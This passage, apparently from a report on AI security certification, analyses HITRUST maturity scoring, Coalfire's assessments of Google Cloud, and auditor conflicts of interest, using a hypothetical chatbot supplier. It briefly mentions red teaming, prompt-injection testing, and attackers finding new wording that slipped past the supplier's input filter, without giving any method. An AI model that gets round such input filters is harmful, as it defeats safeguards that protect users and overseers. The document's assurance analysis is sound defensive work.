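AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a bank's file on a high-risk AI system could include the test methods, acceptance criteria and results. A bank that uses Pellworth's chatbot can reasonably ask for all three from the latest quarterly test.

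Coalfire's AIMS+ combines certification against ISO/IEC 42001 with tests of the client's AI models for bias, explainability, robustness and security vulnerabilities. Coalfire (2025) launched it on the day it announced its accreditation for the standard. The audit itself does not require an attack on the models, and the tests make up for that. The auditors could check that Pellworth has a process for retesting each new version, and the testers could find out how one version behaves.

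Neither the press release nor the longer article by Young gives a test method, a number of attempts or a pass mark, or explains whether a poor result would affect the certificate. The certificate covers only the management system, so the bank would have to ask Pellworth for the test report separately. It should also check which tests Pellworth bought. Young lists red teaming and tests for prompt injection under "AI Security Testing", separately from "AI Model Testing", and the security tests would be the most relevant to control C.

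Coalfire presents the model tests as a way for clients to find and fix problems before they deploy a model. For Pellworth, that would mean testing one version before its release. If Coalfire tested version four in June, the bank would still need a later test to find out whether version nine can withstand the wording that attackers discovered in August.

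## Scoring how mature a control is

After testing a control, the assessor has to turn the results into a verdict. Pass or fail is the simplest verdict, but it suits some results badly. Suppose Pellworth's manager reviews access to the model weights every quarter in production but never in the training environment. A pass would be wrong, and a fail would give Pellworth the same result as a company that has never reviewed anyone's access. A maturity score would give Pellworth partial credit.

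HITRUST bases its certificates on such scores. HITRUST (2020) argues that assessors who check only whether a control is in place give a poor picture of an organisation's risk. HITRUST adapted its scoring model from PRISMA, a NIST method for reviewing security programmes. PRISMA drew on a process-improvement model from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Reasoning that nobody can manage what they don't measure, HITRUST replaced NIST's last two levels, testing and integration, with "measured" and "managed".

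| Level | What the assessor asks | Points | Example for control A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Do the company's rules require this? | 15 | A rule that someone must review access to every copy of the weights |
| Procedure | Do instructions explain who does it, when and how? | 20 | Steps for exporting the list, checking it and removing accounts |
| Implemented | Does the company do it on all the systems in scope? | 40 | The reviews themselves |
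| Measured | Does the company check that it keeps working? | 10 | A quarterly count of accounts that belong to former employees |
| Managed | Does the company act on what those checks find? | 15 | A process for dealing with a bad count |

HITRUST published these weights in September 2020. Its *Requirement Scoring Calculator* supports both the current weights and an older set, so anyone comparing scores from different years should check which set the assessor used.

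The two AI certifications use different parts of the model. According to HITRUST (2024), the assessor scores only implementation for ai1. For ai2, the assessor scores policy, procedure and implementation, and the company can choose to include the model's last two levels.

A complete document can describe a poor control, so HITRUST is generous in saying that policy and procedure essentially cover design effectiveness. Pellworth's written procedure for approving model updates looked sound, but the assessor found that it did not link the signature to a particular file.

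### How evidence becomes points

At each level, the assessor judges coverage and strength, which together give one of five ratings. Coverage is the share of the requirement's elements that the company has dealt with. Strength means something different at each level. For a policy, it depends on whether the policy is in writing, and for implementation, it is the share of systems or facilities in scope that have the control.

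| Rating | Range | Share of the level's points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | 0–10% | 0% |
| Somewhat compliant | 11–32% | 25% |
| Partially compliant | 33–65% | 50% |
| Mostly compliant | 66–89% | 75% |
| Fully compliant | 90–100% | 100% |

Full points for implementation require at least 90% on both coverage and strength. A company with ten AI systems could therefore leave a control off one of them and get the same score as one that had it on all ten. HITRUST's *Documenting Exceptions* tells assessors that an exception will typically reduce strength or coverage, but a company that fell from 100% to 92% would lose no points.

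If parts of the scope differ, the assessor rates each part and takes the average. HITRUST gives the example of two data centres with separate procedures for maintaining fire extinguishers, one rated at 75% and the other at zero. The average is 37.5%, which falls in the "partially compliant" range and earns 50% of the points, a third more than the unrounded average would give.

At the measured level, a *measure* is a regular check on how a control performs, with a named person who collects the data and a written method. A *metric* is a measure that the company also tracks over time against a stated target or limit. Either is operational if the control's owner or someone under the owner's influence prepares it, and independent otherwise. If coverage is complete, an operational measure earns 25% of the points, an independent measure 50%, an operational metric 75% and an independent metric 100%.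 A control therefore scores higher when its owner sets a target and tracks performance against it than when an internal auditor checks the control without a target.

For the managed level, the assessor looks at how the company deals with problems its measurements reveal. An unwritten process earns at most 25%. To get full points, the company needs a documented process that involves the right managers, tracks each problem and decision, and accounts for cost, risk and the effect on the company's work. A company that measures nothing gets no points for this level either.

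Assessors still have to use judgement, as one of HITRUST's examples shows. A teaching hospital requires encryption on every portable device. It has encrypted its smartphones and Windows laptops but left a few Macs unencrypted because its researchers objected. The hospital gets full points for policy, 75% each for procedure and implementation, 25% for measured and nothing for managed. HITRUST's guide prints the total as 62.25, but the weights give 62.5.

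The implementation score is more uncertain. HITRUST says Windows devices make up 95% of the hospital's environment, which would fall in the "fully compliant" range, yet it rates implementation as "mostly compliant". Its guide calls the ranges illustrative and leaves the rating to the assessor. An assessor who applied the ranges literally would give the hospital 72.5, ten points more, even though its Macs are unencrypted.

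### Control A scored in full

Suppose Pellworth has complete policies and procedures for control A. The requirement has four elements: list every account that can read the weights, check each one, remove any that nobody needs, and record the reasons. The manager does the first three everywhere but never records her reasons. Her coverage is 75%, which earns 30 of the 40 points for implementation and gives the control a score of 65.

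In a second case, the manager does all four things for the production copy and none for the master copy in the training environment. The assessor rates the production environment at 100% and the training environment at zero. The average of 50% earns 20 points, and the score falls to 55. The two environments count equally, even though only the chatbot program can read the production copy and 40 employee accounts can open the master copy.

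In a third case, the reviews are as incomplete as in the second, but Pellworth's internal auditor now counts the unreviewed accounts every quarter. This independent measure earns 50% of the points for the measured level. The auditor sends the count to the head of engineering, who decides informally what to do about it, which earns 25% of the points for the managed level.

| Level | Points available | Reasons not recorded | Master copy not reviewed | Master copy not reviewed, but counted |
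|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Procedure | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Implemented | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Managed | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| **Total** | **100** | **65** | **55** | **63.75** |

The extra 8.75 points in the third case reflect Pellworth's new knowledge of a problem, but the same people can still open the master copy. The head of engineering may have decided to leave their access unchanged, because HITRUST counts accepting a risk as one way of treating it.

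Under ai1, the first case would score 75 and the other two would both score 50, because only implementation counts.

### What an average can hide

HITRUST awards a certificate if these scores average at least 83 for ai1, or at least 62 for ai2, across all the AI security requirements.

An assessment can include up to 44 of these requirements. If Pellworth had all 44 in its ai1 assessment and scored 100 on 37 of them and zero on the other seven, its average would be 3,700 ÷ 44, or about 84, and it would pass. An eighth zero would lower the average to about 82, and it would fail. The seven zeros could include the requirements on access to models, control over changes and filtering of inputs, so Pellworth could pass without control A, B or C.

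An ai2 assessment gives points for documents, so a company can pass even if some of its controls exist only on paper. Under HITRUST's weights, a control with complete policies and procedures scores 35 even if nobody carries it out. A control that is also fully carried out, but earns no points at the measured and managed levels, scores 75. Suppose that 14 of Pellworth's 44 controls existed only on paper and the other 30 scored 75. The average would be just over 62, so Pellworth would reach the pass mark without carrying out almost a third of its AI controls.

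The average also depends on how many requirements are scored. Assessors leave out any that do not apply, and each zero lowers the average more when fewer requirements remain. HITRUST tries to stop companies from using these exclusions to avoid awkward questions. For example, a company that bans wireless access points can't have the requirements on them left out, because an employee could install one without permission, and the assessor has to ask how the company would find out. The same reasoning would apply if Pellworth banned its engineers from keeping private copies of the weights.

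These cases are extreme, because a company that has properly implemented 37 AI controls is unlikely to have ignored seven others completely. But they show that a reader can learn little about any one control from the average, and a bank may care about only two or three controls.

### The limits on averaging

HITRUST has other rules that make such results less likely or easier to see. The first is that a company can't get the AI certificate without the underlying certification, because HITRUST reasons that AI security can't be reliable if the ordinary systems beneath it are insecure. To earn the underlying certification, a company has to reach the pass mark in every domain, such as access control or incident management, and a high score in one domain can't make up for a failing score in another.

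This helps more with ai2 than with ai1. In an r2 assessment with ai2, HITRUST includes the AI requirements in each domain's average. If six ordinary requirements in a domain scored 75 and four AI requirements were documented but not implemented, the domain's average would be 59, and Pellworth would lose both certificates. In an e1 or i1 assessment, the domain averages cover only the ordinary requirements, so all seven zeros could be in the same domain without affecting its average.

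Companies also have to plan repairs. HITRUST's *CAPs and Gaps* requires a corrective action plan in an r2 assessment if all of these conditions hold:

- the requirement scores less than 71;
- its implementation is less than fully compliant;
- it belongs to a group of related requirements, called a control reference, that HITRUST makes compulsory for r2 certification;
- that group also averages less than 71.

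If a requirement scores below 71 but does not meet all the other conditions, HITRUST records it as a gap and does not require a plan. The AI requirements follow the rules of the underlying assessment, so these conditions apply to ai2.

All three of control A's scores are below 71, and it isn't fully implemented in any of the three cases, so whether Pellworth needs a plan depends on the group's average. If control A scored 55 and two related requirements scored 80, the average would be just under 72 and the assessor would record only a gap. Averaging can weaken one of the rules meant to limit its effects.

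According to HITRUST's *CAP Review* (2021), a corrective action plan has to name an owner, an action and a completion date. The assessor reviews the plan for specificity, clarity, spelling and grammar. At the one-year check on an ai2 certificate, the assessor looks at the plans again. Until then, a customer may be relying on a certified company that has only promised to fix the fault. The gaps and plans typically appear in the final report, so a customer who sees only the certification letter can miss them.

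The third safeguard is HITRUST's central review of the assessor's work. Under the *Quality Assurance Process*, an analyst examines the scope, the test plans and the assessor's time sheets, and repeats the testing for a sample of requirements chosen by risk. HITRUST draws a separate sample from the AI requirements. If the analyst has serious doubts, *Escalated QA* provides for a further inquiry, which may include another sample, into whether the problems are isolated or likely to affect the whole assessment.

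This review is an advantage over schemes in which nobody outside the firm repeats any tests. If an assessor had wrongly given full marks to seven of the 44 AI requirements, and HITRUST repeated the tests for five chosen at random, HITRUST would have about a 60% chance of picking at least one of the seven. A sample chosen by risk might do better. But the review is meant to find wrong scores. If the assessor had correctly given those seven requirements zero, the analyst would agree with every score and the average would still be 84.

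### Coalfire's assessment of Google Cloud

HITRUST scores use a published scale, but not all assessment results do. In late 2023, Google had Coalfire assess Vertex AI, the Google Cloud platform on which customers build and run AI models, and described the result with a word that had no published scale.

*Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024) describes how Coalfire compared Vertex AI with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Coalfire broke the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into 72 assessment objectives and analysed each in terms of testing, evaluation, verification and validation over the life of an AI system.

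The other was a readiness assessment against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO had published that year. Coalfire modelled it on a certification audit and held interviews about how Google had implemented the standard's requirements and the controls in its annex. In such assessments, Coalfire reports gaps as major or minor nonconformities.

Pote and colleagues work for Coalfire, and their account of the results is favourable and fairly general. Google had built on its existing processes for information security. Its AI risk assessment already had scoring criteria, a schedule and a process for treating risks, and Google had added an analysis of the harms AI might cause. People from security, privacy, compliance and ethics shared responsibility for AI. Google monitored for inaccurate or unfair outputs using automated evaluation, human evaluation and red teaming.

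Google's own article has a bolder headline, *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI: 'Mature,' ready for governance, compliance*. In it, Manfra and Godfrey write that Google invited Coalfire to measure its "alignment and maturity" against the two frameworks. But the word "mature" occurs only once in the body, where they quote Ian Walters, a Coalfire assessor, as saying that Google's AI principles "provide a mature foundation for AI development". The headline applies his description of the principles to Google Cloud AI as a whole.

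Neither company's article gives a score, a scale, or the number of objectives Google met out of 72. Neither lists any nonconformities or includes the assessor's report. Manfra and Godfrey write that the assessment allowed Google to enhance its security, which suggests that Coalfire found something to improve, but they don't say what.

Customers could reasonably conclude from this that Google had started early, and that experienced outsiders had spoken to its staff and seen a serious programme. But this wasn't enough to show that any particular control on Vertex AI had worked, especially as the ISO/IEC 42001 part relied on interviews. Coalfire also had a commercial interest in a good relationship with Google Cloud, and later announced a product integration with it (Coalfire, 2026).

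Google has since obtained stronger evidence. On 6 December 2024 it announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its Gemini chatbot app in *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024). Twelve days later, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced an accredited certificate for Google Cloud's AI management system. The certification now covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page.

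None of these pages names the certifier. Google refers readers to IAF CertSearch for the certificate. The certifier is unlikely to have been Coalfire, which announced its ANAB accreditation for this standard only in June 2025. Ernst & Young CertifyPoint (2026) issued Google Cloud's quality management certificate, but it may not have issued the AI one, because a company can use different certifiers for different standards.

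Google also wrote that the Gemini certificate shows that Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly", but it acknowledges on its website that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls. The certificate is better evidence than the word "Mature" because an auditor had to decide whether Google met published requirements, but it does not give customers a maturity score.

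The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) also named Google Cloud the first company to earn its "Valid-AI-ted" badge. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Google Cloud Platform* shows the badge on a self-assessment of general cloud controls, which Google renewed in June 2026. The "AI" in the name refers to how the Alliance grades the answers, though a buyer could easily mistake the badge for an assessment of Google's AI.

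### How far to trust a maturity score

The best argument for maturity scores is that they show progress. If Pellworth extends its reviews to the training environment, its score for control A rises from 55 to 75, and its customers can see the improvement. Under pass-or-fail grading, a company just below the passing mark looks the same as one that has done nothing, and a company just above it has no reason to do more.

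HITRUST also argues that mature controls are more likely to keep working. It cites research by Forrester Consulting, which found that organisations with the most mature identity and access management had roughly half as many breaches as those with the least mature. The finding is relevant to a control such as A, but it is based on a different maturity model from HITRUST's. The mature organisations may also have had larger budgets and better staff, which would have reduced their breaches anyway.

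Credit for measurement is particularly useful for AI. When attackers found a new wording in August, Pellworth's filter stopped catching their messages, even though no one had changed the filter. A company that tested its filter each week with recent attacks, and tracked the share blocked against a stated minimum, would have had a good chance of noticing. HITRUST's measured and managed levels give credit for this tracking, but ai1 leaves them out and ai2 makes them optional, so Pellworth could earn either certificate without scoring any points for it.

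The main objection is that good documents can make up for weak practice. Suppose a small company reviews every account in both environments every quarter but has never written down its policy or procedure. If everyone understands and follows them, the unwritten policy and procedure each earn 25% of their available points. The control scores 3.75 for policy, 5 for procedure and 40 for implementation, a total of 48.75. Pellworth, with perfect documents and no reviews of its master copy, scores 55. HITRUST could fairly reply that an unwritten control may disappear when the person who runs it leaves, but for a bank worried about stolen weights this year, the small company is still the safer supplier.

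HITRUST has also made it easier for documents to earn full marks. Under its 2020 guidance, a written policy that managers had neither approved nor communicated earned only half the points, and one approved but not communicated earned three-quarters. The 2023 rubric distinguishes only between documented policies, undocumented policies and no policy.

Scores from different schemes can't be compared, and even HITRUST's two AI scores are hard to compare with each other. If Pellworth fully documented all its AI controls and implemented each at 75%, it would average 75 under ai1 and fail. Under ai2 it would average 65 and reach the pass mark, although ai2 accompanies the more demanding assessment. It would then probably have to write many corrective action plans, and face the one-year check.

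A bank can avoid much of this confusion by asking Pellworth for the implementation rating of each control it cares about, along with any exceptions and corrective action plans. The bank could not tell from an overall score of 63.75 that nobody reviews the 40 accounts that can open the master copy, but with an implementation rating of 50% it would at least know to ask which half was missing.

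## Conflicts of interest when assessors sell certification

A 50% rating for control A is bad news for Pellworth, which chose and pays the firm that has to deliver it. Most assessors probably report what they find anyway. But several companies gain from a favourable result, each for its own reason, and a rule that restrains one may not restrain the others.

### Who gains from a good result

Suppose Tarnbrook Certification now has its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and charges Pellworth $20,000 a year. If its auditors report that nobody reviews access to the master copy of the weights, Pellworth may choose a more lenient certifier next time. The auditors can avoid this without lying, by calling the fault minor or accepting Pellworth's argument that the training environment is out of scope.

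The conflict is stronger if the same firm also sells help preparing for the assessment. If Tarnbrook's consultants wrote the procedure for control A and forgot the service accounts, Tarnbrook's auditors would have to report their colleagues' mistake, a conflict that auditors call self-review. They might also miss the mistake in good faith, because people who trained together tend to have the same idea of what a complete list contains. If the advice brought in $80,000 and the audit $20,000, an auditor who upset Pellworth would put the larger sum at risk too.

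Scheme owners also earn money from assessments. A company must buy its ai1 or ai2 report credit from HITRUST before it submits its results, so HITRUST earns the fee even if the company fails. HITRUST's conflict of interest comes from future sales, because companies that expect to fail may not apply.

A compliance software vendor can influence a SOC 2 report without appearing in it. These vendors sell programs that collect evidence for the auditor, and some also refer their customers to an auditor. If 60 of an auditor's 100 clients come from a single vendor that has promised them all a report within weeks, an auditor who asks for another month on one report risks losing the vendor's other referrals as well as that client's fee. The next section discusses one such vendor, Delve.

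AIUC combines the most roles. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. It also has an interest in selling insurance for AI agents, and every certified company is a possible policyholder. Because it helps companies close their gaps before the tests, it is partly testing its own advice.

Insurance could also make AIUC stricter. If a hijacked agent would lead to $2 million in claims, a weakness that raises the yearly chance of a hijacking by five percentage points costs the insurer an expected $100,000 a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to refuse a weak agent. A firm that only takes a commission, while another insurer pays the claims, has much less reason to refuse. A buyer who hears that insurance backs a certificate should therefore ask who would pay the claims.

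### What the rules forbid

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, has the strictest rule on advice. As NABCB reproduces it, a certifier must not offer management system consultancy to anyone. The ban covers the certifier's whole legal entity and any other entity the certifier controls. A certifier also can't do internal audits for clients it certifies.

The ban may not cover a sister company, which has the same parent as the certifier but may be neither part of it nor under its control. The standard calls advice from a related company a significant threat to impartiality, and describes waiting at least two years after the advice ends before certification as a "recognized mitigation". If Tarnbrook Advisory, a sister company, finished writing Pellworth's AI policy on 31 March 2027, Tarnbrook Certification could wait until 31 March 2029 to certify Pellworth. But the wait is not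 compulsory, and a certifier could try to persuade its accreditation body that another safeguard was enough.

ISO/IEC 42006 goes further for AI by barring a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier can teach public courses if they contain only generic information. It can also examine a client before the audit, but only to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. During an audit it can point out room for improvement, but it must not recommend a specific solution. For example, Tarnbrook's auditor could tell Pellworth that its list omits service accounts, but couldn't design the new list.

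The two standards also cover some ways around these rules. A certifier can't present an internal audit as an "inspection" or "assessment" to escape the ban. Its marketing must not link it to a consultancy or imply that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant. The certifier must also examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, though Pellworth can still choose, pay and replace its certifier.

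Accountants who write SOC 2 reports must follow the AICPA's code of conduct, which relies more on judgement. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April 2026, explains the procedure for situations no specific rule covers. The accountant identifies anything that threatens independence, decides whether the threat is significant, and applies safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, the accountant must turn the work down. This approach can cover arrangements nobody foresaw, but the person who decides whether a threat is significant is often the one who would lose the fee.

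Most of the article concerns software vendors. It warns accountants about exclusive referral arrangements, vendors who sit in on discussions with the client, and deadlines set without regard to how much evidence the work requires. Some contracts let the vendor sell the software and the examination as a package and set the price of both, although the accountant is supposed to set the examination fee. Others make the accountant pay the vendor for access to evidence. Some also forbid the accountant and the vendor to disparage each other, which could stop the accountant from telling the client about a problem with the software. Advertising a "100% pass rate" may also break the code.

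If a payment between the accountant and the vendor amounts to a referral fee, the accountant may have to disclose it in writing to the client, Pellworth, which probably already knows about the arrangement. The bank that relies on the report has no right to this disclosure and would have to ask about the payment.

KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) repeats many of these warnings and advises companies to ask auditors about any business relationships with software vendors. KPMG sells SOC 2 examinations, so it has a commercial reason to make customers wary of cheaper competitors, but the questions are still sensible.

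HITRUST's best protection against lenient assessors is that it reviews a sample of the assessor's work in every assessment. This review can expose generous scores, whether the assessor gave them to keep a client or for some other reason. It helps less with HITRUST's own conflict of interest, because the reviewers work for HITRUST, which sells the report credits.

### Coalfire's services and safeguards

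Coalfire sells most of the services that can create these conflicts. On its *AI Risk Management* page, the company offers to write a client's AI governance documents, identify its risks and plan how to address them. It also offers readiness reviews, penetration tests (attempts to break into the client's systems) and a formal "AI Governance Attestation" that the client has taken appropriate steps to manage AI risk. A client that bought all of this would receive Coalfire's endorsement of a programme that Coalfire had helped to build. Coalfire doesn't say on the page whether the same client can buy both the advisory work and the attestation, and it doesn't describe the attestation as an accountant's opinion.

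Coalfire's marketing for ISO/IEC 42001 also presents preparation and certification together. *Lead the Way in Responsible AI with Confidence* offers, in a single sentence, to help customers implement an AI management system and achieve certification. Young lists "Preparation and support for formal certification" under the same heading as full audits, and quotes a certified client, Jon McLachlan of the software company Augment Code, who calls Coalfire "instrumental in helping us align our AI practices with ISO 42001".

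That sounds like praise for a consultant, and it suggests that at least one client didn't clearly distinguish the help from the audit. It doesn't show that Coalfire broke a rule, because McLachlan may have meant that the auditors explained the standard clearly and found real gaps, which the rules allow. He also doesn't say which part of Coalfire he dealt with. The quotation appeared in June 2025, a month before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, but the general ban on consultancy already applied.

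The discount on HITRUST reports creates a different kind of conflict. Janko and Beam (2024), in *Now Available! HITRUST AI Certification*, announced special prices on report credits for the new AI certification for companies that signed up with HITRUST or Coalfire before the end of 2024. Coalfire, which once described itself as the number-one HITRUST assessor, also belonged to HITRUST's AI working group. It was therefore helping to promote a scheme under which it would later judge customers. Early buyers got the discount whether they passed or failed, and Janko and Beam do not mention any commission for Coalfire.

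Coalfire keeps its certification business separate from the rest of the company. It founded Coalfire ISO, later renamed Coalfire Certification, in 2013, when other parts of the company were already auditing for SOC reports and payment-card schemes. Coalfire Certification states that it manages neutrality for each auditor and client account. An external committee reviews these measures and can make decisions that affect the business. The lead auditor can recommend a certificate, but a central team decides whether to issue it. These safeguards are sensible, but the statement does not specify a waiting period between advice from another part of Coalfire and certification.

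Advisory work can come close to auditing. In its 2023 data sheet *ISO advisory services*, Coalfire offers to draft a client's core documents, carry out its yearly internal audit and help it choose an accredited certifier. During the certification audit, the advisers answer the auditor's questions about documents they wrote. The sheet covers security, quality and privacy, not AI. This would be ordinary consultancy if the client chose an unrelated certifier, but if it chose Coalfire Certification, Coalfire staff would be answering their colleagues' questions about Coalfire's own work. The two-year wait is meant to prevent this.

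Coalfire Certification sells some preparation itself. According to Coalfire's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Services*, it runs a one- or two-day workshop that includes a gap analysis and ends with a list of findings ranked by severity. The workshop can comply with ISO/IEC 42006 if the staff only assess the client's readiness and don't suggest solutions.

A second offer is harder to reconcile with the rules. Coalfire's *Comprehensive Security, Privacy, AI, and Quality Audits* describes readiness assessments for several standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, in which a client can undergo "a mock audit directly from certification body staff". ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from preliminary activities that "themselves take the form of an audit". One could read the clause as banning only mock audits that lead to improper advice, and ANAB may have accepted that reading. A customer could reasonably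 ask Coalfire how it keeps the mock audit within the rule.

Other firms state more plainly in public how they separate certification from consulting. PwC Canada certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and offers advice on management systems only to companies it does not certify. A-LIGN's *Impartiality, Inquiries, and Audit Methodology* states that the firm does no ISO management consulting and doesn't audit clients for whom it has done other work. These are the firms' own descriptions, like Coalfire's, but a bank can at least check a supplier's invoices against them.

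### Evidence from other kinds of audit

Nobody has run a large experiment on whether conflicts of interest distort assessments of AI security. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two regions.

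The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to the new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also based auditors' pay on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

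Late that year, the colleges took readings at plants in both groups. The table compares their readings with the auditors'. The last row is a calculation that assumes auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Plant hired the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
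| Excess reported by the auditors, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Share of the auditors' passes that were false | 34% | 8% |

Under the old system, about one in three passes was false. The auditors often reported figures just below the limit. For soot and other airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit under the new one, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. The plants also responded to the new system, and their average pollution fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

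The main lesson for AI security is that a conflict of interest can corrupt most of a market, and that the same firms may become much more accurate when their incentives change. The 29-point figure probably doesn't apply to AI security. A college can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but there is more room for honest disagreement about whether Pellworth's access rules are adequate. That makes leniency harder to prove, and could make it either more or less common. SOC 2 reports also go to customers who may ask questions, whereas Gujarat's regulator had largely stopped relying on the audit reports because it believed they were false.

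A price too low to cover a proper audit is a warning sign for AI assessments too. Plants that hired their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. If a proper examination of Pellworth would cost the assessment firm $15,000 (15 days of an experienced assessor's time at $1,000 a day), a quote of $6,000 should make the bank suspect that the assessor plans to skip some tests.

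*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions in 5,819 factories that supply international brands. One large auditing company carried out all the audits, in 66 countries, between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, or when its members had less training.

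The study was observational, and nobody checked the audits with a second inspection, so the true number of violations is unknown. But the researchers compared audits of the same factory, which rules out the explanation that worse factories had different payers. The brands usually decided who paid, and according to the researchers' interviews, they didn't base this on a factory's record. Payment was a background factor in the study, not one of its main hypotheses.

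The inspectors' work resembles an assessment of controls A and B, since they interviewed people, read records and had to decide what to write down. Short and colleagues also cite earlier research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or had lucrative chances to sell the client something else. The finding about selling something else is the most relevant to firms that sell both advice and audits.

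The third study looked at certificates instead of auditors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal with about half a million other popular sites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs tested sites for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. Edelman argued that bad sites had more reason to seek a seal, and that TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. By Edelman's count, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any changes in response.

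Certified suppliers can be more likely to be insecure than uncertified ones even if a certifier favours good companies. Suppose 80 of 100 AI suppliers are secure, and 40 of those get a certificate. If 15 of the 20 insecure suppliers also get one, because they need it more, then 15 of the 55 certified suppliers (27%) are insecure, compared with five of the 45 uncertified suppliers (11%).

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe's standards covered privacy, not spam, so Edelman was partly testing for things it had never promised. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

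Edelman's comparison with BBBOnLine, a stricter seal, suggests that payment doesn't always lead to lax certification. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, close to TRUSTe's maximum of $7,999, but only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. With so few bad sites, its advantage over uncertified sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. BBBOnLine later stopped accepting applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

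This is a reason to prefer AI security schemes in which assessors test systems over those in which they mainly read the applicant's answers. Nobody has data on AI suppliers comparable to SiteAdvisor's data on websites, so a similar study of AI certificates isn't possible yet.

### Whether reputation already keeps assessors honest

Assessors can reply that dishonesty would be bad for business. A certifier with 150 clients would be foolish to risk its accreditation for one of them, and a certificate from a firm known for leniency would soon be worthless. This argument has some merit. The audit firms in Gujarat behaved much better once somebody was likely to check their readings, which suggests that they cared about being caught.

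Whether the threat is large enough depends on how often a certifier gets caught and what happens to it then. Suppose Tarnbrook would earn $60,000 from Pellworth over three years, and an honest report on control A would give Pellworth a 30% chance of leaving. The honest report would then cost Tarnbrook an expected $18,000. In the earlier example, the accreditation body had an 8% chance of examining Pellworth's audit in a given year. If it would notice the leniency half the time, Tarnbrook has a 4% chance of being caught that year.

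Losing its accreditation might cost Tarnbrook $3 million, a year's fees from its 150 clients. If the accreditation body withdrew accreditation in one such case in ten, the expected cost of leniency would be $12,000, less than the cost of honesty. If it did so in half of them, the expected cost would be $60,000, more than the cost of honesty. One in ten seems more realistic, because only one of the 78 entries in ANAB's register of withdrawals mentions a failure to meet requirements. Professional pride may well keep Tarnbrook's auditors honest anyway, but then that pride, rather than the threat of losing accreditation, protects the bank.

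Gujarat's ordinary system also had penalties. Auditors needed fresh certification from the regulator every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, yet false passes were common. A reputation for leniency can even help an assessor, because it attracts the companies that hire assessors. It hurts the assessor only if those companies' customers, such as banks, start to refuse certificates from lenient firms, and most customers cannot tell which firms are lenient.

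### Remedies

The Gujarat experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and her colleagues thought several would be weak alone.

Random assignment stops a company from shopping for a lenient assessor. A scheme owner such as HITRUST or AIUC could draw assessors at random from its own list of approved firms. The draw would have to include only firms with the right skills, and the pool may be small. Sensiba counts only six AIUC-1 auditors, including itself. Companies could also no longer negotiate a price, so somebody would have to set a fair one. Assignment is hardest under ISO/IEC 42001, because no single organisation controls which certifier a company uses, though a large bank could still name the assessor for its own suppliers.

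Paying assessors from a central pool breaks the direct link between the client and the fee. If 100 companies each paid $30,000 into a pool run by the scheme owner, an assessor's income from Pellworth wouldn't depend on Pellworth's satisfaction. But Duflo and colleagues point out that a pool does little if companies can still choose their auditor, because a lenient auditor would attract more clients. The scheme owner would also need to be impartial, which it may not be if it wants to sell more certificates.

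The Gujarat evidence supports rotation least, because audit firms there were already limited to three consecutive years at the same plant. An auditor who has to leave Pellworth after three years still wants a good reputation with its next clients. Short's finding about returning auditors is a better argument for rotating the individual assessors, who may grow friendly with the client or keep looking in the same places. But new assessors need time to learn the system, and might take longer to discover a separate training environment.

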